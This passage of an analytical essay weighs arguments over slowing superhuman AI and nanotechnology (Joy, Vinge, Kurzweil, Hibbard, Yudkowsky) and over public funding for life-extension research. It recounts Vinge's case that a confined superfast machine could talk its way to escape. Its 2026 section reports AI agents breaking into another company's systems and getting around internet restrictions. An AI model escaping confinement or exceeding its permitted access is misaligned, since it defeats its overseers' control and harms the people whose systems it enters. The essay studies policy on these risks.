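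Kling put the chance of a significant shortfall in Social Security at about 5 per cent and the chance of a climate catastrophe caused by carbon dioxide at less than 1 per cent. If preventing a shortfall costs nothing, a 5 per cent chance of one is enough reason to act. At a 1 per cent chance, paying to prevent a climate catastrophe makes sense only if the catastrophe would do more than 100 times as much damage as prevention costs. Kling agreed that a climate catastrophe was the larger worry because it could be so much worse than a shortfall.

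Pension cuts are more painful than he suggested. As one of his readers pointed out, people who expect a smaller pension have to save more and spend less in the meantime. The economist Barkley Rosser commented that, as he remembered it, President Bush's plan would have cut benefits substantially for people born around the end of the baby boom. They would also have had too little time to build up the private accounts meant to replace those benefits. If Congress reversed the cuts twenty years later, it could not give those people back what they had gone without. Still, a pension cut is easier to reverse than most policies, and people who learn of it decades ahead have time to adjust.

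Kling counted the irreversible cost of acting on climate change but not the irreversible effects of waiting. A government can stop subsidising solar panels next year, but much of the carbon dioxide that people emit this year will stay in the air for centuries. Kling thought climate models were unreliable, which made him more worried about a catastrophe. He said he could live with the moderate, gradual warming that the models forecast. The world has since warmed at about the rate they projected, but even moderate warming does damage, which grows with each year of emissions.

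The cost of climate action varies too. Another reader, Mike Moffatt, cited research suggesting that a carbon tax could in some cases produce a net economic gain if the government used the revenue to lower income taxes. Congress could also repeal the tax if cheap clean energy arrived early. Kling favored acting early on pensions because the cost was low and reversible. The same is true of such a tax, so by his reasoning a government should not wait to adopt it.

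## Whether governments could stop or slow the technology

Kling and Schroeder asked what governments should do about other problems while they waited for the technology. Others disagreed about whether governments could stop or delay it. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up some of the research. Vinge thought a ban would fail, and Kurzweil thought a broad one would make the dangers worse. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted a public movement to make governments regulate artificial intelligence.

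### Joy's case for giving up research

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up research on a technology because it seems too dangerous. Joy proposed it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He had given a short version of his warning in October 1999 in *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

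1. By 2029, people should be able to mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 1999.
2. With such computers they will be able to redesign genes and build materials atom by atom, and within a century they may build machines more intelligent than themselves.
3. Nuclear weapons often required large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or rare knowledge and facilities. Small groups will be able to use the new technologies, which makes them much harder to control.
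4. Some of the products could copy themselves, so a single release might spread without limit.
5. People should therefore give up the most dangerous research before anybody completes it.

A millionfold improvement in thirty years is twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. That is slower than Kurzweil expected, so Joy's alarm did not depend on the law of accelerating returns.

In the 1999 talk, Joy asked only for a discussion of what people want to become. He did not think science could settle the question and wanted the answer to come from "our spiritual, artistic, and ethical values". His essay went further and drew an angry response. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropians' website a month later, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years.

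The third step of Joy's argument weakens the fifth, because if small groups can do dangerous work with cheap equipment, governments will struggle to enforce an agreement not to do it. Joy's best answer is to act early. In 2000 nobody had the technology yet, and most of the research still took place in universities and large companies, which governments can supervise. But the earlier governments act, the less they know about which research will turn out to be dangerous.

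### Vinge's argument that a ban would fail

Vinge had already considered a ban in his 1993 essay and rejected it.

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. These advantages are too attractive for every competitor to pass up.
3. A law or custom against such machines therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
4. If the Singularity can happen, it will, even if all the world's governments understand the threat and fear it.

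The third step is about a ban that only some people obey. The fourth assumes that every government fears the machine, and it needs another premise. Each government would then have a reason to agree on a ban and a reason to cheat. Whether the agreement held would depend largely on how easily governments could catch one another cheating, which Vinge did not discuss.

A ban that fails to prevent a superhuman machine may still delay it. Suppose the leading country would build one in 2029 and its nearest rival in 2032. If only the leader bans the work, the rival still builds the machine, as Vinge predicted, but three years later than the leader would have.

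The value of those years depends on how long researchers need to learn how to make the machine safe. If they need until 2031, the delay gives them enough time, but if they need until 2050, it changes little. The delay could also do harm if the rival is less careful than the leader would have been. Vinge's argument shows that a country should think about who comes second before it stops, but not that stopping is pointless.

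Vinge also doubted that people could build the machine and keep it under control. One proposal was to confine it and examine its results. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. In what felt like an hour to the masters, the prisoner would have about 114 years to devise "helpful advice" that would lead to escape. Another proposal was to build strict rules into the machine. Vinge expected rules strict enough for safety to make it clearly less capable than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. This argument relies on his first premise, which is less certain here because a machine that reliably does what its owner wants may also be worth more to the owner.

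Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity would begin. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions," he wrote, comparing it to an avalanche set off by something small. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building an artificial one, but by the end of the essay he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge thought a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

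### Kurzweil's testimony to Congress

In April 2003 the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The committee was considering a bill to create a national research programme and, according to InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns*, authorise $2.1 billion for it over three years. The hearing's briefing paper, which opens the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), summarised Joy's essay and added that many experts thought his fears belonged in science fiction.

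Kurzweil was the first witness, and he answered Joy by name.

1. Nanotechnology advances on hundreds of fronts, in small steps that are each harmless.
2. To give it up, people would have to give up practically all technology, which would take a totalitarian state.
3. A broad ban would push the work underground, which would interfere with the benefits and make the dangers worse.
4. Governments should therefore let the work continue, steer it and develop defences against its misuse.

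This is a good argument against banning everything smaller than 100 nanometres, but a much weaker one against banning one kind of device. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil himself accepted narrow relinquishment, such as an agreement among researchers not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

Kurzweil offered the computer virus as evidence that defences can keep up. When these self-copying programs first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but defenders had kept the damage to a nuisance, even though the industry had no regulation or licensing. He expected the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that people would respond far more seriously to something lethal.

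Success against computer viruses is a poor guide to success against biological ones. Defenders usually learn about a new computer virus from its first victims, then repair the damage and restore the lost files from copies. This method would work badly against a biological virus if the first outbreak killed millions of people. Kurzweil pointed out that biologists cannot test defences against a biological weapon on people and must follow drug regulations at every step, whereas a terrorist "does not need to put his 'innovations' through the FDA", the American drug regulator. He used this to argue for faster approval of defences.

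Kurzweil told the committee that existing safety regulations were sufficient for the nanotechnology of the time, mainly tiny particles in materials and drugs. He wanted defences such as antiviral medicines to get much higher priority, and he wanted rules that let developers use animal tests and simulations where human trials were impossible. He also thought it appropriate to spend 3 to 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget on ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done.

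According to *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), committee members Brad Sherman and Chris Bell took up a similar idea, asking their colleagues to set aside 5 per cent of the research money for such studies. On a budget of $2.1 billion, that would have been $35 million a year.

Other witnesses relied on something like Vinge's premise. Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, spoke in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) of "a vast international economic and military momentum" behind the field. According to a newspaper report reproduced by Langdon Winner, a political theorist who also testified, the experts told the committee that nobody could stall nanotechnology because scientists in other countries were working on it too. Winner (2003) wrote that he was the only witness to question the basic case for funding nanotechnology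 ahead of other national needs. He suggested that panels of ordinary citizens assess new technologies.

A technology's inevitability does not by itself justify funding it. If other countries will develop it anyway, a government could save its money and buy the results. The case for funding also requires that being first matters, because the leader gains an advantage or can make the technology safer. Neither benefit is obvious for every use of nanotechnology, although both are plausible for weapons.

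Kurzweil based his testimony on a calculation that the parts of machines and electronics were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part 1,000 nanometres across in 2003 would measure about 32 nanometres by 2023. He forecast that most technology would therefore be nanotechnology by the 2020s, and that people would be able to make almost any product for pennies a pound and stay healthy indefinitely. Parts on chips have shrunk that far, but people still cannot make almost any product that cheaply or stay healthy indefinitely.

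A narrow ban on self-copying nanomachines would have done little harm or good, because nobody has learned to build the kind that Joy feared. A broad ban would have stopped the production of modern computer chips. This supports Kurzweil's objection to broad relinquishment, even though his timetable was wrong.

### The Singularity in a congressional study

Congress passed a version of the nanotechnology bill later in 2003. Joseph Kennedy, a congressional economist, discussed the Singularity in the Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007). He borrowed a scheme of four generations of nanotechnology from Mihail Roco, an official who had helped to lead the government's programme. The generations ran from passive materials, such as sunscreen particles, to designed molecular systems, expected between 2015 and 2020. Kennedy added a possible fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)".

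He did not predict a Singularity in 2020. Elsewhere in the study he mentioned futurists who expected one around mid-century, and left readers to decide whether to believe them. He also wrote, mistakenly, that the growth rate of every exponential curve eventually becomes almost infinite. He was more careful about society. He expected daily life to change much more slowly than science, since businesses had taken over a decade to go from replacing their typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the Internet.

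Kennedy answered three of Joy's fears. Most scientists had dismissed the idea of tiny robots that multiply until they consume everything, partly because the robots would have no clear source of energy. He took the danger of engineered diseases more seriously, but did not see how society could avoid it completely without also giving up possible cures for cancer. He thought Joy was probably right that technology was heading toward machines more intelligent than people, but wrong about the harm. He argued that the benefits of technology had always vastly outweighed its dangers, and that society had eventually found ways to manage even the worst of them.

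This historical record is weak evidence about superhuman machines, because every earlier technology was a tool that somebody controlled. Vinge had written that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Kennedy argued against testing every product before sale, because a policy strict enough to stop asbestos might also have delayed thousands of harmless products. That concern is reasonable for products a company can withdraw, but nobody could withdraw a disease or a machine that had escaped.

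He made modest requests. He wanted labels on products containing nanomaterials, and he wanted companies to give their safety test results to the Food and Drug Administration, which would publish clear evidence of harm. He also suggested making it easier for companies to do safety research together and giving the national nanotechnology programme its own budget. None of these proposals dealt with machine intelligence. Kennedy reported "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term threats to humanity.

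He also predicted that the government would lose much of its ability to steer nanotechnology as private investment replaced public money. He took this as a reason not to expect much from public involvement. It could equally be a reason to act early, while the government still paid for much of the research and could attach conditions.

### Hibbard and the Singularity Institute

Hibbard expected superhuman machines within the century and thought politics would decide whether they were safe. In May 2003, a month after the hearing, he criticised the Singularity Institute's safety guidelines in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003).

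1. The most powerful machines will run on computers that cost billions of dollars, so corporations and governments will own them.
2. The owners will give the machines their own values, which means profit for corporations and political or military power for governments.
3. Researchers with better intentions will not be able to prevent this, because wealthy organisations will hire them, buy their ideas or seize them.
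4. Only a strong public movement can force the owners to protect everybody's interests, by getting governments to regulate artificial intelligence through an agency that monitors its development.

The institute had taken nearly the opposite position. It expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", and instead counted on the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem of safety.

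Yudkowsky (2003) replied by e-mail the next day. He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He thought it would be fairly easy to choose a set of values that represented all of humanity, but very hard to make a machine that had them. He said people who argued about whose values to use were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because the machine would not do what any of them intended.

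Yudkowsky also thought Hibbard was picturing the wrong kind of machine. He thought regulation might make sense if companies improved their systems gradually and at about the same rate, and if officials could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe, but he expected neither. He was worried about a hard takeoff, and said he might leave anything slower to ordinary politics.

Hibbard (2003) answered that he had never called the problem easy. Regulation might fail, he wrote, but without a political movement "unsafe AI is a sure thing". He pointed out that officials already checked the safety of nuclear reactors, and that Americans had decided through democratic politics to stop building new ones. The example shows that a democracy can give up a valuable technology, but it gives his argument limited support because the cost of reactors also influenced the decision and other countries kept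 building them, as Vinge would have expected.

Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no previous supporter of regulation had met this challenge. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the danger of having no rules, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate. He also sent the institute a draft regulation.

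The challenge was fair, because a rule that officials cannot apply protects nobody. But Yudkowsky's position gave him a strong reason to want governments involved. He had written that no guidelines he could produce would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem deeply enough to have written them. If so, careless projects will stay dangerous whatever the institute discovers, and somebody has to stop them or finish before they do. He evidently came to agree, since in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to training large AI models.

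In an e-mail about the first Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained that the programme included nobody who favoured regulation. He wanted a movement like those for the environment and consumer safety, and treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Hibbard's *Open Source AI* argued for publishing the designs of intelligent machines so that many people could look for errors and corruption.

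Hibbard never asked for a ban. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he thought it would be impossible to slow the technology down because investors, politicians, armies and doctors all had strong reasons to want it. He accepted Vinge's premise about competition but still wanted a political movement to decide whom the machines served.

### How the date changes each argument

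All these proposals need time, but for different things.

| Who | Proposal | If superhuman machines come sooner | If they come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Give up the most dangerous research | The need is more urgent, but countries have less time to agree | Countries have time to agree, but it is harder to tell which research is dangerous |
| Vinge | Shape the initial conditions | Most of the important choices have already been made | People have more chances to influence the outcome |
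| Kurzweil | Accept narrow limits and build defences | The threat may arrive before the defences | The defences have time to improve, but so do the weapons |
| Hibbard | Build a public movement and regulate | The movement may start too late | The movement has time, but a distant danger attracts fewer people |
| Singularity Institute | Solve the technical problem first | Researchers may not finish | Researchers have longer, and officials may learn what to regulate |

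The environmental movement gives a rough idea of how long Hibbard's plan might take. Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her book about pesticides, in 1962, and the United States set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. At that pace, a movement that began in 2003 would have had its agency by 2011, too late for the early end of Vinge's range but eighteen years before Kurzweil's 2029. However, Hibbard was asking people to organise against a machine that did not exist, whereas people in the 1960s could already see dead birds and polluted rivers.

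If superhuman machines are expected soon, a short delay is more valuable when safety work is almost complete, and nearly worthless when it has hardly begun. If they are expected much later, a ban is harder to sustain, because governments would have to enforce it for decades while computers became cheaper and more people learned how to break it. Anyone who wants to slow the technology therefore needs to estimate how long the safety work will take as well as when the machines will arrive, but none of these writers estimated the time needed for safety work.

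### Attempts to slow down in 2026

The question returned in 2026. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that promise. The other two proposals need competitors to agree.

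OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently paused some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic announced the same month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around restrictions on its internet use. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

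The American government did not require any of these pauses. CBS News quoted President Trump saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not agree to limit development.

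Vinge's claim that laws would fail is still untested, because neither government tried to stop the technology. His premise about competition has better support. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Google announced a new leading model days after OpenAI's September pause.

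The pauses show that a company can give up some advantage when its own systems frighten it, even if no law requires it to. But two weeks is too short to show whether a company would keep waiting while rivals caught up.

A ban might also be easier to enforce than Joy feared. He expected dangerous technologies to be small and portable, but training a leading AI model now takes a data centre that can use as much electricity as a city. Like a uranium processing plant, such a data centre is hard to hide. But the finished model is a set of files that a thief could copy, so inspectors would have to find the project before it was complete.

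## Whether governments should fund life-extension research

Joy and Hibbard wanted governments to restrain a technology, while de Grey wanted them to prepare for one and help pay for it. He began *Escape Velocity*, his 2004 article in *PLoS Biology*, by siding with an opponent, Leon Kass, against the biologist David Sinclair. Kass, a bioethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, had debated Sinclair on the radio that January. Sinclair said that critics of life-extension research were raising a false alarm, because medicine could extend the human lifespan only modestly, perhaps by 30 per cent. Kass answered that a modest success in science encourages people to go further, often much further than they expected.

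De Grey's appeal for money was unusual because he told readers that the change Kass feared was likely and that they should start planning for it. Several prominent gerontologists were telling the public that their work would not change society much.

1. The first treatments will give people enough extra years to receive better ones, so modest life extension will lead to extreme life extension.
2. Long before those treatments exist, a striking result in middle-aged mice will convince the public that they are coming.
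3. The resulting panic could destabilise the world economy.
4. When human treatments arrive, restricting them to people who can pay, as happened with AIDS drugs, would invite violence.
5. Once nobody is frail, governments can stop paying retirement benefits. They should count on that saving and set money aside early, so that the treatments are scarce for only a short time.

The argument is urgent only if the mouse result is near. De Grey's dates implied that the panic would begin by about 2014 and that people would then wait 15 to 90 years for a treatment. A government could sensibly save up for 15 years, but if the wait were 90 years, most of the people who had panicked would die untreated. De Grey's answer was that "we don't know how long we have", which is a better reason for cheap preparations than for expensive ones. A drawback of the $100 million a year he wanted for mouse research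 was that it would make the panic start sooner.

A year later, de Grey (2005), in *Extended life spans within reach*, told the story as fiction for CNN. In his imagined 2020, the software billionaire Larry Ellison has guaranteed mouse research $100 million a year for ten years, and by 2015 treated mice live five years instead of three. Firefighters' pay triples, and taxes then rise by 30 per cent to fund clinical research and train people to give the treatments. The real Ellison made no such gift. A 30 per cent rise in American federal taxes alone would have raised roughly $650 billion a year in 2005, vastly more than the $1 billion the fictional Ellison gives in total.

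### The case against much longer lives

Kass had explained his objection in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001). Setting aside the effects on society, he thought a longer healthy life would not be good even for the person living it, and called our finitude "a blessing for every human individual, whether he knows it or not". He argued that more years would not bring proportionately more pleasure, and doubted that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games. He also argued that limited time makes us take life seriously, whereas Homer's immortal gods live shallow and frivolous lives. He allowed some exceptions, such as the desire for understanding, which does not depend on having limited time.

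Kass also argued that even a modest request for more life expresses a wish never to grow old and die, because someone who wants ten extra years cannot explain why twenty would be too many. De Grey made nearly the same connection between modest and extreme life extension, but he based it on how research progresses rather than on what people want.

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), by the President's Council on Bioethics, makes a stronger argument than the tennis player example. A person tired of tennis can take up something else, and anyone who finds 80 years enough can refuse the treatment, but one person's refusal would not prevent the social effects the Council described. If treatments kept everybody in their prime for decades, older people would have little reason to retire, and the young would wait behind what the Council called "a glut of the able". Businesses, armies and governments would adapt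 more slowly, because they get many of their new ideas from new leaders. People who felt no approaching decline might also have fewer children. Although each person would gain by taking the treatment, its universal use could leave everyone worse off.

The Council admitted that much of this was speculation, and some members doubted that awareness of death makes people want children. It also conceded that the moral case for longer life might outweigh every objection. It raised the best counterexample itself, which was that somebody in 1900 could have asked the same questions about raising American life expectancy from 48 to 78, a change the members welcomed. They replied that this change had let more people reach an ordinary old age, whereas slowing ageing could raise the maximum human lifespan and produce a society with no precedent. The chapter lists worries to weigh and does not call for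 a ban or a cut in research money.

### Bostrom's replies

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a kingdom that sends thousands of old people to a dragon every evening. The king builds a railway to deliver them and spends a seventh of the economy on the arrangements. When engineers propose a missile that could kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality objects that being eaten is part of human dignity. A small boy then says he wants his grandmother back, and the crowd takes his side. Bostrom says he took the adviser's phrases mostly verbatim from real writers, and he cites "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" (Kass, 2003), an essay that gives Kass's own views and not the Council's.

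The story is effective against the idea that something is good because people have learned to live with it, but less effective against the Council's argument. The dragon is an outside enemy whose death leaves the kingdom much as it was, while the Council feared that ending ageing would change families, careers and governments. Bostrom mentions those problems only on the last page, where the king says there is some reorganising to do. He also has the project succeed in twelve years, after the chief engineer asked for twelve to twenty and warned that she could guarantee nothing.

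Bostrom argued more directly in his review of the same year, *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*. Societies already spend large sums on cancer and heart disease so that people can live longer in good health. Anyone who thinks longer healthy lives are bad should therefore prefer medical research that is unlikely to succeed, which would be very odd. He added that biologists could find no meaningful line between the processes that cause disease and those of normal ageing.

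The Council could accept all this and keep its objection, because it distinguishes treatments by their outcomes. By its own figures, eliminating diabetes, cancer and all cardiovascular disease would raise American life expectancy to about 90, and few people if any would live past the present maximum of 122. A treatment for ageing could extend lives well beyond that. But these figures also show how little more life people would gain from curing diseases one at a time, which is the main scientific argument for studying ageing instead.

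Bostrom also answered the ethicist Audrey Chapman, who asked whether it is right to study ageing while many people lack clean water. He pointed out that rich countries spend so little on the biology of ageing that it is a strange place to look for savings. This is a fair reply to people who single out the field, but it would be weaker if the field received the much larger budget he wanted.

### What is a year of delay worth?

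Bostrom thought critics should ask of every problem that longer lives might cause whether avoiding it is worth up to 100,000 lives a day, the approximate number of people who die of ageing. Over a year that comes to

100,000 × 365 = 36.5 million

which was more than the population of Canada. If a cure arrived in 24 years instead of 25, it would prevent or postpone about that many deaths.

The calculation assumes that the money will bring the cure forward. The table shows the results if de Grey's requested $100 million a year for ten years, $1 billion in all, has only a chance of doing so.

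| Chance that the money brings a cure forward by one year | Expected number of deaths prevented or postponed | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 36.5 million | $27 |
| 10% | 3.65 million | $274 |
| 1% | 365,000 | $2,740 |
| 0.1% | 36,500 | $27,400 |
| 0.01% | 3,650 | $274,000 |
| One in a million | 36.5 | $27 million |

The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that distributing malaria nets saves a life for several thousand dollars. If de Grey's programme had a 1 per cent chance of success, it would be about as good a use of money. At 0.1 per cent it would be several times worse, but its cost per life saved would still be far below the several million dollars that American regulators were willing to impose to prevent one death.

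Nobody knew which row was right. The chance of success depends on both whether a cure is possible and whether this particular billion dollars would speed it up. If each is 10 per cent likely, the combined chance is 1 per cent, but a sceptic could put each at 1 per cent and get 0.01 per cent. The benefit also depends on who receives the treatment. A slow start would not reduce the total if the whole rollout happened a year earlier, but if half the world never received the treatment, the benefit would halve.

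The argument that delaying a cure for ageing leads to more deaths does not depend on de Grey's dates, since moving a cure from 2100 to 2099 would prevent about as many deaths as moving it from 2030 to 2029. The date still affects how much funding would help, because a cure that is a century away probably depends on discoveries in other fields, and money spent now would do less to hasten it. It also determines whether today's voters would benefit. Someone who accepted Kurzweil's timetable might even see less reason to fund a long programme, since superhuman machines would soon take over the research.

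Acting too quickly can also lead to more deaths, as Bostrom's story shows. A week before the launch, the king could fire the missile early and save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years. At 100,000 deaths a day, about 146 million people would die in that time. Another week of checks would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the chance of failure by more than about half a percentage point. The king orders the checks. The same reasoning would justify careful trials of a treatment for ageing, even if 100,000 people died each day the trials lasted.

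### The Longevity Dividend

*In pursuit of the Longevity dividend* (Olshansky, Perry and two colleagues, March 2006) asked Congress for thirty times as much money a year as de Grey wanted. Its much more modest goal was to slow ageing enough to delay all the diseases and disabilities of old age by about seven years. Robert Butler, one of the four co-authors, had been the founding director of the National Institute on Aging.

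They chose seven years because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly that often. Delaying ageing by seven years would therefore halve the risk at every age and make a 60-year-old as healthy as a 53-year-old had been. They expected this to bring a greater benefit than eliminating cancer or heart disease. Researchers had already extended the disease-free lives of mice and rats by about 40 per cent.

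| | De Grey | Longevity Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 million a year for ten years | $3 billion a year |
| What it would pay for | Repairing damage in middle-aged mice | $1 billion for the biology of ageing, $1 billion for age-related diseases, $500 million for clinical trials and $500 million for prevention |
| Goal | Treble the mice's remaining lifespan, then treat people | Delay human ageing by about seven years |
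| When | About ten years for mice, 25 to 100 for people | No year given, but in time for the baby boomers |

Olshansky and colleagues called dramatic increases in life expectancy unrealistic, citing the paper against SENS that three of the four had signed. Yet their goal is closely related to de Grey's. At his threshold for escape velocity, death rates fall by 10 per cent a year, which halves the risk of death at each age in about six and a half years. The first seven years of escape velocity would therefore deliver roughly the Longevity Dividend. Olshansky and colleagues did not claim that further gains of the same size would follow.

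Their proposal did make some bold promises. It implied a loose deadline, since the youngest baby boomers will turn 80 in 2044. In the Alliance for Aging Research's press announcement, *In Pursuit of the Longevity Dividend*, Daniel Perry said the aim was not a 170-year-old person, but that "it should take 80 years to get to be 60". That would be a delay of twenty years, almost three times the target in the article he had co-written.

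According to the article, less than 0.1 per cent of the $28 billion budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or under $28 million, went to the biology of ageing. Bostrom had quoted an estimate of 0.02 per cent, or $5.6 million, and suspected that the best level might be at least a hundred times higher. The difference between the two estimates probably depends on which projects count as research on ageing itself.

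Bostrom argued for public funding on grounds that did not depend on either timetable. Any product would require so much basic research first that the profits are too distant to attract drug companies. Trials that measure lifespan could then take decades. Stipp (2018), in *Transformative Promise of Aging Science*, argued that reliable biological markers of ageing would cut this to a few years. The Food and Drug Administration could then set rules for approving drugs that target ageing, which would give companies a reason to develop them. A government could fund research on the markers whether it expected people to live to 90 or 1,000.

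### Pensions and long-lived citizens

The most common practical objection, which one of Kling's readers raised, is that longer lives would bankrupt pension systems. De Grey expected retirement benefits to end along with frailty. Olshansky and colleagues expected healthier people to work longer, save more and draw on public programmes for less of their lives.

Both replies assume that governments will raise the pension age. Suppose people work from 20 to 65 and die at 80, which gives three years of work for each year of retirement. If they live seven years longer and still retire at 65, the ratio falls to about two. Keeping it at three would mean raising the pension age by five years and three months, and people would still have almost two more years of retirement than before.

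AFAR's *What is the Longevity Dividend?* quotes a later estimate, from a 2013 study that Olshansky co-wrote, that delayed ageing would be worth $7.1 trillion over fifty years. That is about $142 billion a year, nearly fifty times the proposed budget, but the figure assumes the research succeeds and has to be discounted for the chance of failure. The same study found that delayed ageing would greatly increase public spending on older people unless the eligibility age rose. Older voters might resist a higher eligibility age, but the political scientist Robert Binstock, whose work Bostrom reviewed, found that they divide along much the same lines as other voters, so a government could probably win some of their support.

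In his 2007 talk about a future without a Singularity, Vinge described a benefit of long lives that the budget debate left out. He proposed that "young old people", still vigorous at a great age, would be good for humanity because someone who might be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care what the world will be like then. Such people would also remember the distant past, and he compared them with the members of early human tribes who lived to between 35 and 65. He concluded that research on longer life might be among the most important work for humanity's long-term safety.

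This opposes the Council's fear that a society full of old people would grow rigid. Vinge said that critics had in mind the failing old people we have always known, and that nobody knows what healthy 200-year-olds would be like. His own hope is therefore unproven too, and he listed the long-term effect of such people among the questions he could not answer. Having a stake in the future does not guarantee foresight, since many 30-year-olds save too little for a retirement they expect to reach.

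### Did the bold dates help or harm?

Some advocates defended extreme claims as a bargaining tactic. In February 2005, Fight Aging!'s *Advance of the Suitable Outrageous Extreme* argued that the public assumes the reasonable position lies halfway between the two most extreme ones. A *National Review* columnist had just placed de Grey's possible lifespan of 5,000 years "between these extremes", with cautious scientists on one side and Kurzweil's hope of living forever on the other. By the post's reasoning, a request for money to add a few decades would look modest next to 5,000 years.

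De Grey defended boldness on the simpler ground that caution had not won ageing research a larger share of biomedical funding. He wrote in 2005 that public funding for the field had roughly kept pace with biomedical spending as a whole, although it deserved far more. He thought open debate would do better.

Many of his colleagues thought the opposite. Their field had spent decades separating itself from sellers of fake remedies, and 51 researchers had signed a statement warning that claims that anti-ageing cures already existed damaged the credibility of serious work. De Grey was not selling a cure, but Estep and his colleagues called SENS "stereotypical pseudoscience", and officials who had to defend a budget would not want to fund work with that label.

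There is little sign that the dates did lasting damage. The field was poorly funded before de Grey made his forecasts, and the Longevity Dividend proposal made none of his claims but still did not get the $3 billion it sought. The quarrel did not prevent cooperation either. *Healthspan Economics*, a reading list, includes a 2010 paper on treating ageing late in life that de Grey co-wrote with Butler, who had signed the attack on SENS five years earlier.

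Bostrom reported a better explanation for the lack of money, given by Richard Miller, who also co-wrote "The Longevity Dividend". Miller argued that senators' parents die of particular diseases, each with its own lobby. Nobody officially dies of ageing, so the field has no comparable group of families to speak for it.

### Where the money went

Public spending since 2006 fits Miller's explanation. The budget of the National Institute on Aging grew from about $1 billion in 2006 to about $4.5 billion in 2024, but most of the increase was for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Congress did not create the $3 billion programme, and in 2013 Olshansky was still writing about the obstacles to it. In 2024 ARPA-H, a newer American agency for ambitious medical research, announced a programme on ageing that includes the kind of markers Stipp had recommended.

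The history of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, shows how hard it can be to fund even a cautious test. In 2006 the physician Nir Barzilai told *The Scientist* that there was no proof it affected ageing itself. He later became the leading advocate of a large trial to test whether it does, and discussed the design with the Food and Drug Administration in 2015. Ten years later he had still not raised the full cost, which was well under $100 million. The drug's patent has expired, so no company would profit much from a good result.

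The investor Peter Thiel pledged $3.5 million to de Grey's programme in 2006, and de Grey later gave about $13 million of his inheritance. Together these sums come to less than 2 per cent of the $1 billion he had asked for. His dates probably did help in this case, because they attracted donors who cared about living much longer and would have had little interest in a seven-year delay in ageing.

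Much larger private sums went to other approaches, including the $3 billion for Altos Labs. Google founded the ageing-research company Calico in 2013, and Sam Altman later put $180 million into Retro Biosciences. In 2023 the XPRIZE Foundation announced a $101 million competition to restore muscle, brain and immune function in older people, about as much as de Grey had wanted for one year.

Bostrom was partly wrong to expect that distant profits would keep private investors away. Altos and several of its competitors were following up a 2006 discovery by the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka, who showed that a handful of genes could return an adult mouse cell to an embryo-like state. Later experiments suggested that a milder version of this process might make old tissue behave like young tissue. De Grey had said that a result in mice would bring in the money. Much smaller results than the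 one he had specified were enough, and the money came from a few rich investors, without any public panic.
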